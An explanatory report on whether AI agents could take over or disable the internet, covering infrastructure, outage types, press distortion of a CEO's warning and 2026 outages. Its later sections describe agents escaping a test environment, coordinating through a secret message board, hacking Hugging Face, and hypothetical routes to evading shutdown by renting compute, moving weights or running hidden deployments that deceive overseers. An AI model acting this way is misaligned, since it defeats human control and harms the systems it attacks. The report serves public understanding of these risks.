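# Could AI systems take over or disable the internet? The public fear, the evidence and how it is assessed

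## What the internet's infrastructure is and what disabling it could mean

The internet is a worldwide system of separately owned computer networks that exchange traffic under common technical rules. Telephone companies, universities, governments and technology firms run the networks, and no central body operates the whole. The networks all depend on the internet's infrastructure, which consists of the cables and routers that carry traffic, the routing and naming systems that devices use to find each other, and the large companies that host and deliver much of what people use. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over "the entire internet". Many security specialists found that far-fetched. Much of the disagreement stems from differences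 in which part of the internet people mean and what they think would happen to it.

### The path of one web request

When a reader in Lisbon opens www.abc.net.au, the site of Australia's public broadcaster, the request leaves her laptop by Wi-Fi and passes through her home router. It then enters the access network, the local lines or radio masts of the company that sells her a connection. Little of this stretch has a backup. Most homes have one line, and a mobile phone offers a second route, but all of a company's customers depend on the same central systems. According to DigiCert (2026), customers of the American carrier Verizon lost calls, texts and mobile data in several regions at once on 14 January 2026, which the company attributed to a "software issue".

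Next, the laptop gets the numerical address for the name through the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users and keeps recent answers to reuse. If the resolver has no recent answer, it works down a hierarchy of servers. The root servers direct it to the servers for .au, which direct it onwards until it reaches the servers responsible for the site.

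The root is probably the best-duplicated part of the whole path, though it sounds like the obvious target. Twelve independent organisations run it, according to APNIC Blog's *Measuring DNS root servers under change* (2025), and Make Tech Easier reports 2,003 server instances on 11 August 2026. The operators' survey, the *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026), lists four different name-server programs, so a flaw in one should leave servers running the others working. The operators do not publish how the load divides among the four, which affects how much such a flaw could disrupt. The root is also needed less often than its position suggests. According to the Root Server Operators' *FAQ*, typically less than 1% of lookups need a fresh answer from the root, and resolvers can keep root answers for up to two days. When a flood of traffic hit ten of the thirteen root identities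 for just under ten minutes in December 2025, the operators heard of no errors visible to users, according to their report *December 2025 DDoS against multiple DNS root servers* (2026).

Away from the root, there is less protection against outages. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), a paper on the servers that connect AI agents to outside tools, cites measurements in which a few cloud providers handled a disproportionate share of the world's DNS lookups. Answers to lookups can also expire very quickly. Geoff Huston of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, and Lixia Zhang of UCLA traced the lookup for www.abc.net.au in *The Internet Runs on Names* (2026). The broadcaster's name points to one that belongs to Akamai, a content delivery company, and the address at the end of the chain can be stored for 8 seconds. Stored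 answers protect users against outages shorter than the storage time, which is two days at the root.

Once the laptop has the address, it can send its request, and routers have to find a path. They rely on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which network operators use to announce their own addresses to the rest of the world and learn which addresses others announce (*BGP in review for 2025*, a 2026 podcast on the APNIC Blog). BGP routes traffic between autonomous systems, each of which is a network or group of networks under one operator with its own number. The global routing table held 83,739 autonomous systems on 8 May 2025, according to The ISP Column (2025).

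Duplication is standard at this layer. A network can connect to two or more carriers and announce its addresses through all of them, so that if one carrier fails, traffic moves to the others. But all networks use the same protocol and place a fair amount of trust in the announcements. In June 2025 a network in Kazakhstan announced routes to root-server addresses without authority, and for about 90 minutes some lookups in the region went to the wrong machines, according to the Root Server Operators' *June 2025 Route Hijack of Root Server Address Prefixes* (2025).

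A request that has to leave the continent will almost certainly travel through a submarine cable. The UN's telecommunication agency, ITU (2026), puts the share of intercontinental data traffic on these cables at over 99%. Busy routes have several cables, so a single cut is more likely to slow traffic than to stop it. UN News (2026) reports 150 to 200 incidents a year, and fishing and anchoring cause over 80% of faults, according to eTrade for all. Many cables run through the same narrow waters, and incidents in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted an estimated 25% of data traffic between Europe and Asia, according to an ITU official in Global Issues' *Invisible highways* (2026).

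The reader in Lisbon can probably load most of the page without using a cable to Australia. Akamai runs a content delivery network (CDN), which keeps copies of other organisations' sites in many places and directs each visitor to a nearby one. But one company controls all the copies, often through one set of software and settings. In November 2025, a single oversized file spread to every machine at the edge of Cloudflare, another CDN, and crashed the software that directs its traffic.

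Huston and Zhang point out that BGP gives networks a standard way to switch from a failed carrier to a working one, and that CDNs have no equivalent. A site's owner can sign up with two CDNs and build a way to switch between them, but may not know that both rely on the same cloud company for storage or logins. Nobody knows how common this is. Huston and Zhang cite a 2019 measurement in which about 90% of consumer traffic came from a handful of very large companies and CDNs, but the figure is old. They also concede that the case for changing the internet's architecture still rests on incidents rather than systematic evidence.

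Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet "was built to survive the loss of any part of it" and has no central switch to flip. This is true of cables, routers and the DNS root, but less true of the companies that run services on top of them. In the big outages that Huston and Zhang examine, the network kept delivering packets while the services were down. Spare copies protect against the loss of a copy, but do much less against a bad instruction that reaches every copy. That weakness is the one to examine when assessing whether AI agents could disable a great deal at once.

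### Terms from security and from AI

A botnet is a large number of compromised devices that someone controls together without their owners' knowledge. The four botnets that US authorities and their partners disrupted in March 2026 consisted mainly of millions of video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026). One way to build a botnet is with a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a service with traffic until legitimate users cannot reach it. The largest flood of 2025, which Help Net Security links to a botnet named Aisuru, reached 31.4 terabits per second, roughly enough to stream 1.25 million ultra-high-definition films at once at 25 megabits per second each.

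An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes many steps towards a goal. A swarm is many agents that work at the same time and share information. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment, coordinated through a secret message board and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei gives this episode as one of his reasons for alarm.

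A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that make up the trained model. The number of weights indicates the model's size and how much memory a computer needs to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A company can monitor the users of a model that runs on its own machines and cut off their access, but it can't do this to people running a downloaded copy.

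Botnets are easily confused with swarms of AI agents. Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* describes a botnet as "a network of AI bots linked together with malware", which is not the usual meaning. A hijacked camera in a botnet runs a small control program and has far too little memory to run a large AI model. The most natural reading of Amodei's warning is that AI agents, running on computers powerful enough for them, would break into devices and then control them as a botnet. In Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that ordinary botnets cost little to keep running, whereas a swarm needs models and computing power.

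### Five outcomes

Someone who says that AI could take the internet down may mean any of these:

1. One service down. A site or an app stops loading and everything else works. Its users notice, and the business behind it loses money. US prosecutors accuse a 22-year-old from Oregon of having done this to the social network X with a botnet, as TechSpot's *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* recounts. Recovery means filtering out the flood or repairing the fault, work for the service's own staff and suppliers.

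2. One large provider down. Sites and apps that seem to have nothing to do with each other fail at about the same time, in many countries, because they all depend on one company. Customers of other providers notice little unless a hidden dependency catches them. Engineers at the provider have to find the bad change, undo it and restart systems that depend on each other. The outages at Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare that Huston and Zhang describe lasted between about 6 and 15 hours.

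3. A country or region cut off. Traffic to and from one place falls sharply or stops, and the rest of the world sees only that the place has gone quiet. Residents lose foreign sites and cloud services, with hospitals, banks and shops among the losers; purely local services may survive. A milder case is the fire of 7 July 2025 at a telecommunications hub in Cairo, which killed four people and which Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, picks out in his review of the year's routing. Recovery depends on the cause. Operators can withdraw false routes within hours, but a burnt exchange or a cut cable needs equipment and crews, and the response time for cable repairs has more than doubled since 2012, according to Sofia Connect's *ITU's submarine cable resilience report puts numbers on a problem*.

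4. Worldwide degradation for days. On every continent lookups fail, routes come and go, and large platforms are up one hour and gone the next, though some private links keep working. Nearly everyone suffers, including the engineers who would have to repair the damage and who normally do so over the internet. Operators of thousands of networks would need to agree, by whatever channel still worked, on which routes and names to trust, and then bring services back in a workable order. None of the outages mentioned so far came near this.

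5. Lasting takeover of a large share of devices. At first there may be nothing to see. Pages load and cameras record, while somebody else holds the controls. The owners of the devices are victims, usually without knowing it, and so is anyone whom the holder decides to attack. Seizing the servers that issue commands is only the start of recovery, because the devices stay open to attack until someone patches, resets or replaces them. After one takedown, tens of thousands of hijacked machines lay exposed to rival operators, as TechSpot reports. A paper from the Belfer Center at Harvard argues that companies and volunteers cannot clear botnets from the internet on their own and that governments have to coordinate across borders.

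A permanent worldwide shutdown is not on the list because a software attack would leave the cables, the buildings and most of the equipment in place, along with the people who know how to run them. The open question is how long a restart would take.

All four kinds of outage can look the same to a single user, since the page does not load. Telling them apart takes measurements from many places at once, such as those the root operators took with a worldwide set of probes to gauge the December 2025 flood. Early reports that "the internet is down" are therefore poor evidence of which kind of outage has occurred.

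Help Net Security reports estimates that put the Aisuru botnet and its successor, KimWolf, at between one and four million devices. Billions of devices connect to the internet, so even four million is well under 1% of them. Taking over anything like "the entire internet" would be far beyond these botnets, but an attacker could launch a record-breaking attack without controlling "a large share of devices".

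### Why takeover and disabling pull apart

A botnet needs a working network, because its operator sends commands over the internet and the devices use the same connections to carry them out. Botnets are often a source of income too. The operators of the four botnets disrupted in March 2026 sold access to other criminals, and some of the attackers demanded extortion payments from their victims. Anyone who used such a botnet to shut down the whole internet would lose both the botnet and the income from it. An attacker who wants to keep a botnet therefore has a reason to keep the internet running. Amodei warns of a "persistent botnet", which, taken literally, means that the internet still works but the wrong people or programs control much of it.

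That reason applies only to attacks on the network as a whole, though. The holder of a botnet can knock out a company, or perhaps a country, and still use the rest of the internet. Craig Labovitz, head of technology at Nokia's traffic-analysis division Deepfield, says in TechSpot's account that the concern used to be websites and "now the concern is countries". The reason also doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to do damage once and has no further use for the devices. Nor does it apply when nobody controls the attack, since a worm that spreads faster than its author intended can clog the links it travels on.

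Public discussion mostly skips these distinctions. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that the more useful question is what "take over" means operationally, and the headlines support her point. *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*, from the campaign group PauseAI, is about software flaws that Anthropic's model Mythos had found in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Such flaws let an attacker control machines, so the danger is closer to takeover than to an outage. The BBC Science Focus headline *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* describes something worse than even worldwide degradation. In the Gulf News article, an AI takeover of the internet could mean attacks on power grids, water, transport and banks. Those attacks would be grave, but they fall outside the scale because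 they would use the internet to reach other targets.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, told CBS News that he doubts agents could paralyse the internet. He accepted that in theory they could cut connections in one region by hacking a power station, or by obtaining an authorised user's credentials and ordering the station to shut down.

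## How the fear entered public debate and how widely it is held

The debate over AI and the internet took its present form between April and December 2026. It began with concern about software flaws and the people who might exploit them. By September, people feared that AI itself would be the attacker, and in November a US cabinet secretary discussed on television whether AI had caused a series of outages.

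### From software flaws to swarms

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave early access to more than 40 software and infrastructure companies so that they could repair flaws before anyone else had a comparable model. *AI May Disrupt The Internet* (2026), a blog post of 16 April, cited Anthropic's estimate that it led its competitors by 12 to 18 months, and warned of serious trouble if nobody secured the internet's core software in that time. The post expressed hope that the episode would end like Y2K, the date fault in older software that programmers repaired before the year 2000.

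By the end of May, BBC Science Focus had published its article on "total internet collapse". The headline said there might be only months to stop it, meaning the time before criminals might get a model like Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated that openly released models were about six months behind the best closed ones, and the magazine concluded that less than a year might remain. The article was much less alarming than its headline. In it, Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said that crashing the internet is "not very useful" to most criminals and that he expected targeted attacks for money, though he thought some states would use such models against other countries.

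In a policy essay published in June, Amodei cited Mythos Preview as proof that frontier models posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity, The Free Press Journal reported. All these warnings were mainly about people using powerful AI tools to do harm.

The summer's incidents added a different danger to the debate, because no person had chosen the target. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it to the intrusion and announced two days later that its own agents were involved, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). OpenAI published its investigation on 26 August. It also disclosed a separate incident in which its agents had used a public wiki as a message board, and Anthropic reported milder incidents of its own.

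Several warnings about AI then appeared in the same week. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in public and warned that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* followed, describing ways this might happen, including a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure. Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September, so many readers saw the warning about the internet as part of a larger story about extinction. That makes it hard to tell whether they were frightened by the internet warning or by the talk of extinction.

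The explanatory articles that followed were more sceptical than the first reports. Sabin, writing for Axios on 15 September, described both panic and criticism among security specialists. Explainers by Barbara Ortutay for the Associated Press (23 September) and by CBS News (28 September) both quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University. He told the Associated Press that a takeover would seem more realistic to him if there were evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. On 12 October, Anthropic published a post on that question, and self-replication became part of the public argument.

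### How the claim changed in retelling

Amodei qualified his one-sentence warning in several ways. He called it "my worry", and he wrote that the swarm "could be capable" of a takeover, without saying how likely a takeover was. He was describing "such a swarm", meaning one more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face and about as misaligned (prone to pursue aims that its developers did not intend). He guessed that a swarm of that kind could exist in 6 to 12 months.

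Within hours, the technology site VentureBeat published the first retelling, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen wrote that a more capable swarm could potentially seize computers across the internet "within half a year". He kept the condition about capability and described the target more precisely than Amodei had, but gave only the low end of Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* kept "could be capable" and the full range but left out the botnet, so a reader can't tell whether "take over" means controlling devices or switching the network off.

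Headline writers cut more of the qualifications. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quoted most of the sentence in its headline but began after "it's my worry". NDTV's *AI Swarm Could Take Over Internet In 6 To 12 Months* put quotation marks around a sentence that Amodei had not written. One version of the headline for Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* left out "could" and read "we're 6–12 months away from AI swarming the internet". All three outlets printed the full sentence further down, but people who saw only the headline on a phone or in search results would not have seen these qualifications.

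Other changes toned the warning down. Amodei wrote of potential damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which the Associated Press explainer reduced to "billions". Gulf News ran the same text under the headline *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, which didn't mention the internet.

News coverage also misreported numbers. Tom's Hardware reported that the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger saw a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade, or about 2030. The article's next sentence quotes him as saying more than 10% "within the next decade", which means by about 2036.

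The press is only partly to blame for this. Nearly every version kept the word "could", and "the entire internet", the part of the claim that security specialists attacked most, is Amodei's own phrase. The retellings mainly left out the condition that the swarm must first become more capable, which obscured the difference between a worry about what agents might become able to do and a forecast of what they will do.

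Readers may also confuse a headline about AI "swarming the internet" with the older "dead internet" idea, which concerns content. Its believers think that programs now produce most of what appears online, including posts, comments and reviews, and that humans are increasingly reading and answering machines. In stronger versions, somebody has arranged this deliberately. Even if they are right, the network still delivers machine-written text normally, and nobody has to break into a device to post it. A botnet of cameras could also grow without adding any text to the web. A count of AI-written articles is therefore no evidence that AI agents could seize routers.

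### The outages of November

For two months after the essay, nobody could point to a large public failure like the one it warned about. Then four organisations had disruptions in five days: Microsoft on 12 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, on 13 November, and JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines on 16 November.

On the evening of 16 November the US Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, discussed the incidents with Sean Hannity on Fox News. He said he was 98% certain that the US was not seeing a cyberattack, and he described the incidents as individually unrelated. He then passed on a theory from someone in the technology industry, whom he would not name, that the cause was "SI". This is short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to the theory, companies had installed programs that write and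 repair their own code, and the repairs had set off a chain of changes in older systems that could not keep up. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense" to him. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) noted that he named no AI program and gave no technical evidence.

The retelling followed the same pattern as in September. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented a suggestion the secretary had relayed as the secretary's own judgement, and added "likely". IBTimes UK connected the outages with Amodei's essay, though it reported further down that investigators had found ordinary technical faults. The two claims have little in common, since Amodei wrote about agents that attack systems nobody asked them to attack, while Mullin's contact was describing botched maintenance.

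Microsoft has published the most detailed explanation of the four. Its email service depends on gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on. In July the company began installing a change to these servers. The change had a defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load. According to Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), testing missed the defect because it was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and the company had tested mainly on weaker ones.

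The change ran for more than three months without trouble. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, onto the same gateways. Roughly 14% of their capacity was out of service when the North American working day brought peak traffic. When the first servers froze, the system sent their connections to the remaining ones, which also froze. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point. Engineers had to revive each server in five steps, and Microsoft declared the incident resolved on 14 November.

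Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, adds that those conditions would have caused no disruption without the defect. The company ruled out a cyberattack and, El Cronista reports, the use of AI tools. The second denial is directly relevant to the theory Mullin relayed. The report is Microsoft's account of its own failure, but it is specific enough for customers and outside engineers to challenge.

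The most dramatic failure was the FAA's, which stopped departures across the United States for about four and a half hours, the longest such halt since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026). Airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days. The day after the halt, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Investigators had not yet established the cause, so his statement is weaker evidence than the later findings.

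Those came on 1 December, when Bedford testified to a House subcommittee. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a new router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying that the technician "ultimately forced it through". This sent a flood of signals over a backup copper line, which spread through the FAA's network and made radio and radar data unreliable at 17 of its 22 regional control centres.

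The analysis is still preliminary, and the parties disagree about parts of it. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, said it had received no such request. L3Harris has not explained why this router caused such trouble when 68 of the same model were already running. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an independent investigation of the contractor and an audit of the FAA's oversight, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Despite these gaps, every available account concerns routers, lines and procedures. Bedford told Congress about a similar router outage in November 2009, long before AI agents were in use. WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation'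 of router led to nationwide ground stop* adds that the 2009 failure had led to new safeguards, which Bedford no longer thinks are effective.

On 10 November, three days before the ground stop, the FAA had announced the expansion of SMART, an AI-supported tool that helps staff manage air traffic. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) called the AI theory "especially convincing" because of this timing. But the tool gives recommendations to human operators, and both government officials and its developer said it had played no part. Large organisations now adopt AI tools so often that almost any outage will come soon after a new one is introduced. The timing would count as evidence only if someone showed how the tool could have affected the system that failed.

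Much less is public about the two failures of 16 November. JPMorgan Chase attributed its trouble to a software bug in a system on its own premises, which delayed transactions between Chase and customers of other banks. A spokesman said the issue was "not cyber-related". At United, pilots reported problems with the system that calculates an aircraft's final weight, and departures stopped for about an hour and 40 minutes. The airline said it had no indication of a cybersecurity problem, but the reports give no underlying cause. It is not clear from either company's statement whether AI-written code was involved, since a person or an AI could have written the code that contained JPMorgan's bug. The theory therefore remains possible for these two cases, but there is no public evidence for it.

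The 98% deserves some scepticism too, even though the later findings fit it. Mullin based it on nobody having claimed responsibility and on officials seeing no suspicious traffic into or out of the systems. The lack of a claim is reasonable evidence against extortionists and some political groups, but poor evidence against agents acting without orders, because there would be nobody to claim responsibility. In July, for example, OpenAI took three days after Hugging Face's disclosure to recognise its own agents in the attack. The chain of faults that Microsoft and the FAA have since described is the strong evidence about November.

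Lists of the outages also made the cluster look bigger than it was. A widely shared post that Townhall reproduced included Bank of America and Wells Fargo along with Chase, though Bank of America said its own services had no outage. Townhall's own list included a disruption at the rail company Amtrak, which it blamed on the airline problems. After two large failures make the news, journalists and readers notice others they would normally consider routine.

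On the previous section's scale of outcomes, Microsoft's outage was the failure of one large provider. The other three were failures in systems that an organisation ran for its own purposes. The internet's shared routing and naming systems did not fail in any of them, but the public was still alarmed. PJ Media's *DHS Secretary Mullin’s Theory About the Recent Outages Is Kind of Unsettling* (2026) recounts that Vice President JD Vance said friends had asked him whether they should build a bunker or stock up on food and water, and he told them no.

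### What opinion polls can show

The views of a vice president's friends don't show how widely the public holds this fear. Several American polls from September and October 2026 covered AI and harm, but none of their reported results concerns a takeover or failure of the internet. The closest questions are about serious harm, human survival and human control.

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online in the four days to 20 September, just over a week after Amodei's essay. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, while 55% thought slowing down would be good and 13% thought it would be bad.

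The essay was part of that slowdown news, so its warning could have reached many people. But someone could follow the news without reading about a botnet, let alone believing in one. "Serious harm to society" could also mean lost jobs, fraud or many other things.

The same poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could produce a three-point difference. Reuters and Ipsos first asked this question in March 2026, so there are no 2025 results for comparison.

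Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, comes closer to the fear of rogue AI, with 73% of respondents concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The Reuters/Ipsos figure is the same, but it answers a different question. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said in the release that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. If the same is true for the internet, more people might fear criminals or hostile states with AI tools than an AI swarm acting for itself, but the reported results do not cover this.

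Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can think this important without expecting humans to lose control of AI. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned the *Terminator* films, but his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

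Jobs also come up in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). In that September poll, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific benefits. Together, these polls show that the public was already inclined to worry when a warning about AI reached it. A pollster would have to ask people directly whether they expect AI to take over or disable the internet, preferably with separate questions about hijacked devices and lost connections. The polls also cover only the United States, although the internet is worldwide.

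## The case that AI agents could soon take over much of the internet

People who take the danger of a takeover seriously mostly reason from the events of July 2026, when a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told it to. They think a more capable swarm could do the same to far more machines. The best-known version of this argument is in Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026. His "worry" was that within 6 to 12 months (between 12 March and 12 September 2027) such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent ...". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

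Amodei's claim is about ability, so he could be right even if a capable swarm never attempted a takeover or a company stopped it in time. It is less clear how far safeguards would change the forecast. Boston 25 News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* reports the warning as a possible takeover within six months to a year unless companies spend more time on safeguards. In Amodei's own sentence, guardrails come in only afterwards, to keep the damage from growing further. The news report is still fair to the essay as a whole, in which Amodei argues for slower development. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make their models safer.

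### The argument step by step

Amodei makes the claim in a single paragraph, in which he argues for some parts and takes others for granted. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

1. AI agents have already attacked targets that nobody assigned to them. Amodei supports this with the July attack, and he mentions less severe incidents at other companies, including his own.
2. AI capability is rising fast. Amodei supports this by pointing to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, which he says is starting to happen across the industry.
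3. A more capable swarm with the same faults could compromise devices faster than people clean them. Amodei assumes this.
4. The swarm could then keep control of the devices. Amodei assumes this too when he calls the botnet "persistent".

If all four premises are true, agents could gain lasting control of a large share of the world's devices. The premises don't imply that the botnet would keep growing until it reached every device, so they don't establish that agents could take over "the entire internet".

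### Attacks that nobody ordered

The best-supported claim is that agents attack targets of their own choosing. Boston 25 News describes three Anthropic models that hacked into three other organisations during testing, and a similar case that Meta disclosed in early August. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May. Researchers linked those agents to hundreds of malicious packages. Cases at three companies make it hard to attribute the July attack to one company's carelessness, and Amodei asks every leading developer to act as if the attack had happened to them.

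In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, people had disabled some of the guardrails. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on purpose, to find out how good the models were at hacking. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the models the public uses than about what can happen when somebody runs a capable model without its usual safeguards. Somebody will probably do that. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on agents beyond human control, argues that nobody can simply impose good alignment on every AI company on Earth.

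Amodei was also struck by how well the agents worked together. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had used the secret message board in July and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to Franzen, the agents divided up the work and shared their discoveries. Some ran experiments that put their own test scores at risk because the results might help the group. This kind of cooperation would help agents build a botnet, because they could all use a flaw that one of them found.

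None of this amounts to a takeover, or even a full escape. Sourbut (2026) sorts the dangers into four types in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. AIs have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of closed environments. The other two types, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside, are still hypothetical, though he thinks they may be near.

In July the agents ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one, IBTimes UK reports. The Aisuru and KimWolf botnets were tens of thousands of times as large, with millions of devices. But the agents weren't trying to collect machines, so the number of servers doesn't measure how many they could have taken.

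### Growing faster than the clean-up

AI systems would have to become more capable to close that gap. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September he said progress had become "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. Both statements are about AI in general, and he assumes that skill at seizing and holding other people's devices will improve at a similar pace.

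Whether a botnet grows depends on how fast it gains devices and how fast it loses them. In an invented example, a botnet starts with a million devices and adds 10% to its total each day, while owners and internet companies clean 5% of them. It would pass a billion devices in under five months, if there were that many it could break into. If the clean-up removed 12% a day instead, the botnet would shrink by half about every five weeks. Because a modest change in either rate can make the difference between a worldwide takeover and a nuisance, people who agree about everything that happened in July can still expect opposite outcomes.

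The argument that attackers would win this race is that a swarm could adapt. An ordinary worm exploits a fixed set of flaws and stops spreading when it runs out of devices that have them. Agents could keep looking for new flaws as people repaired the old ones. In July, agents found a previously unknown flaw in the system that OpenAI used to isolate them. Meanwhile, small companies, schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can need years to patch their software and build defences, according to Gulf News.

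This makes rapid growth plausible but doesn't establish the rates, and Amodei doesn't estimate them alongside his warning. He also assumes that the future swarm will have "a similar level of misalignment" to the one in July, which means AI companies would make their models more capable within a year without making them much better behaved. That could well happen, but it is also the part of the argument that the companies can control most.

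### Why nobody might be able to switch it off

If OpenAI's agents had built a large botnet in July, OpenAI could still have stopped the agents, because their weights never left its own computers. Hyperdimensional points out that someone could have unplugged those computers if all else had failed. The hijacked devices would still have contained their small control programs, but no agents would have been left to find new flaws or respond to defenders. The kind of botnet Amodei fears would last much longer if the agents also kept running.

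Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from new technologies, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Gulf News one way this could happen. An agent willing to bend the rules to reach its goal could contact a company that rents out computing power and find a way to run there, where its developer could no longer turn it off. The agent would either pay for the service or run at the expense of customers who "just don't know that you're there". It could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting hold of money such as Bitcoin. Aguirre was describing a possibility and gave no date for it.

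The comparison in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) fits this scenario well. A plant or animal that people bring to a new continent can do harm without hostile intent. Once it is breeding in many places, clearing it from one achieves little, so the early weeks matter most. The comparison applies only if AI agents can copy themselves outside the systems where people keep them, which the July agents did not try to do.

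Hyperdimensional goes further than Aguirre and treats such agents as inevitable. The essay takes the term "self-sovereign" from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. She and her co-authors use it for AI that decides for itself what to do, obtains and pays for its own computing, moves its weights between providers and adapts its tools as circumstances change. According to the essay, today's best systems may already have these abilities, and if not, they probably will soon. An agent would not need to be conscious to protect its computing power, money, passwords and copies. Having a long-term objective would give it reason to, because it would fail without them.

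Hyperdimensional states that the July agents did not copy their weights or look for other computers to run on. The argument for self-sovereign agents therefore rests much more on what would be rational for a capable agent than on what agents have done so far.

Agents might also persist inside the AI company that runs them. Platformer quotes a researcher who expects that in six months the most capable agents will probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment" there, meaning a hidden and lasting operation of their own. They could then draw newer and stronger models into the swarm and weaken the company's security and monitoring. Because these agents would already be in a large data centre, this route avoids a common objection to the takeover scenario, that very few computers elsewhere can run the best models. However, the agents would have to spend months deceiving the people best placed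 to catch them.

### Who claims how much

Of these sources, only Amodei speaks of the entire internet. Aguirre describes agents that escape and spread. Hyperdimensional predicts that people will live alongside rogue swarms that nobody owns. The researcher in Platformer thinks a rogue deployment could "spiral all the way to a takeover", but she means agents that gain power from inside an AI company, and she doesn't mention a botnet.

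Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Amodei within hours, which may have made the warning look better supported than it was. In the statement Franzen reproduces, Altman agreed that the industry needs "to pace the frontier" and promised to let in independent evaluators, but he did not mention botnets or the 6-to-12-month timeframe.

Even Amodei may mean less than his phrase suggests. Sourbut estimates that ordinary cyberattacks cause trillions of dollars in damage a year worldwide and calls this largely manageable. Hundreds of billions more would be a serious loss, but that seems low for a takeover of the whole internet. The figure makes more sense if the network kept running while agents controlled many of its devices, or if defenders regained control of the devices fairly soon. Supporters can probably defend the claim best when it is limited to "much of the internet".

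### What should happen by which date

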